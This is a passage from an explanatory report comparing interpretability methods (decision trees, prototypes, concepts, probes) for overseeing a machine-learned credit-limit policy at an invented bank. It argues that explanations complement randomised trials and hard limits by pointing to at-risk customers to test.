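| Trees | Strong if a small tree makes the decisions, weak if it only copies a network | Weak: most trees output an action with no forecast | Partial: the bank can track the accounts and returns at each leaf | Strong: reviewers can read every rule and prove some properties |
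| Prototypes | Weak: nobody can read the measure of similarity | Weak: one customer's later history says little about the average | Partial: distance can flag unfamiliar accounts | Partial: officers can dispute a comparison, but not see what produced it |
| Concepts | Partial: names the main reasons, but other information may leak through | Partial: the bank can check the concepts against facts, but they don't forecast profit | Partial: accuracy is measurable if someone keeps supplying labels | Strong: reviewers can correct a concept and see whether the decision changes |
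| Probes | Partial: show what information a network holds, and whether it uses it if edits confirm this | Weak: they don't compare decisions with results | Weak: the bank has to refit them after each retraining | Weak: few reviewers can examine a network's internal numbers |

Using a small decision tree as the policy, with separate forecasts of income and losses, would meet more of these requirements than any single method. No method can substitute for independent experts who have the authority to get a policy changed, or determine which costs to customers the bank's reward should include.

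### What prototype and concept methods still lack

A bank that wanted to rely on prototypes would need evidence that its officers correctly understand what similarity to a prototype means. The published studies measure rewards, agreement with the original policy and people's predictions. They don't systematically change one feature at a time to see which differences affect the distance. They also don't establish that distance to the nearest prototype can warn of failures, or that a retrained policy would keep similar prototypes. A bank could test all of this with its own records in a few weeks.

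For concepts, the largest gap is that nobody has measured how much hidden information leaks through them in policies. The main leakage tests used image classifiers, and training a policy for long-run reward may cause more leakage. Concept predictors also need testing with labels from bank employees instead of labels from a game's code.

Most of the evidence for both methods comes from games, simple control tasks and driving. The exceptions are an insulin-dosing simulator and a study that used prototype patients to examine the estimated value of a sepsis policy. Neither tested whether lenders make better decisions with the explanations. A suitable study would give credit officers real past accounts, include cases the policy got wrong, and compare prototypes or concepts with a plain list of account figures. It would also follow the accounts long enough to see who repaid.

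### Whether outcome tests and limits are enough

Some would say the bank doesn't need to explain the policy at all, because a large randomised trial measures what the policy earns regardless of how it works, and caps keep the losses tolerable. SR 26-2 also accepts benchmarking as an alternative, and a false explanation can make staff less careful. This argument is strong for executing share orders, where results come quickly and a desk can stop the program within seconds.

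It is weaker for credit limits. A trial takes two years and covers only the economic conditions of those years. It may also include few of the customers who matter most. If one customer in 1,000 has just lost a job and borrowed elsewhere, a group of 14,400 accounts contains about 14 such customers, too few to show whether the policy treats them badly. Hard limits don't show which customers the policy harms. The bank also owes refused customers specific reasons, whatever the trial shows.

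An explanation can suggest where to test. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) found that a policy for hedging options on the S&P 500 share index consistently held less than delta, the standard hedge. A bank that knows this about its policy can look for markets in which holding less would be costly. Simple formulas fitted to the policy kept much of its economic signal but failed in some market conditions. The paper concludes that interpretability and tests under different conditions are part of the result, not "cosmetic additions".

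The invented bank should use the trial to decide whether to launch the policy, and should apply the limits regardless of the explanation. The explanation is most valuable for finding the 14 customers, since nobody would otherwise know to look at people who had both lost a job and borrowed elsewhere. The bank can then create 1,000 artificial accounts like theirs and test the policy on them, without waiting for a recession to produce real ones.
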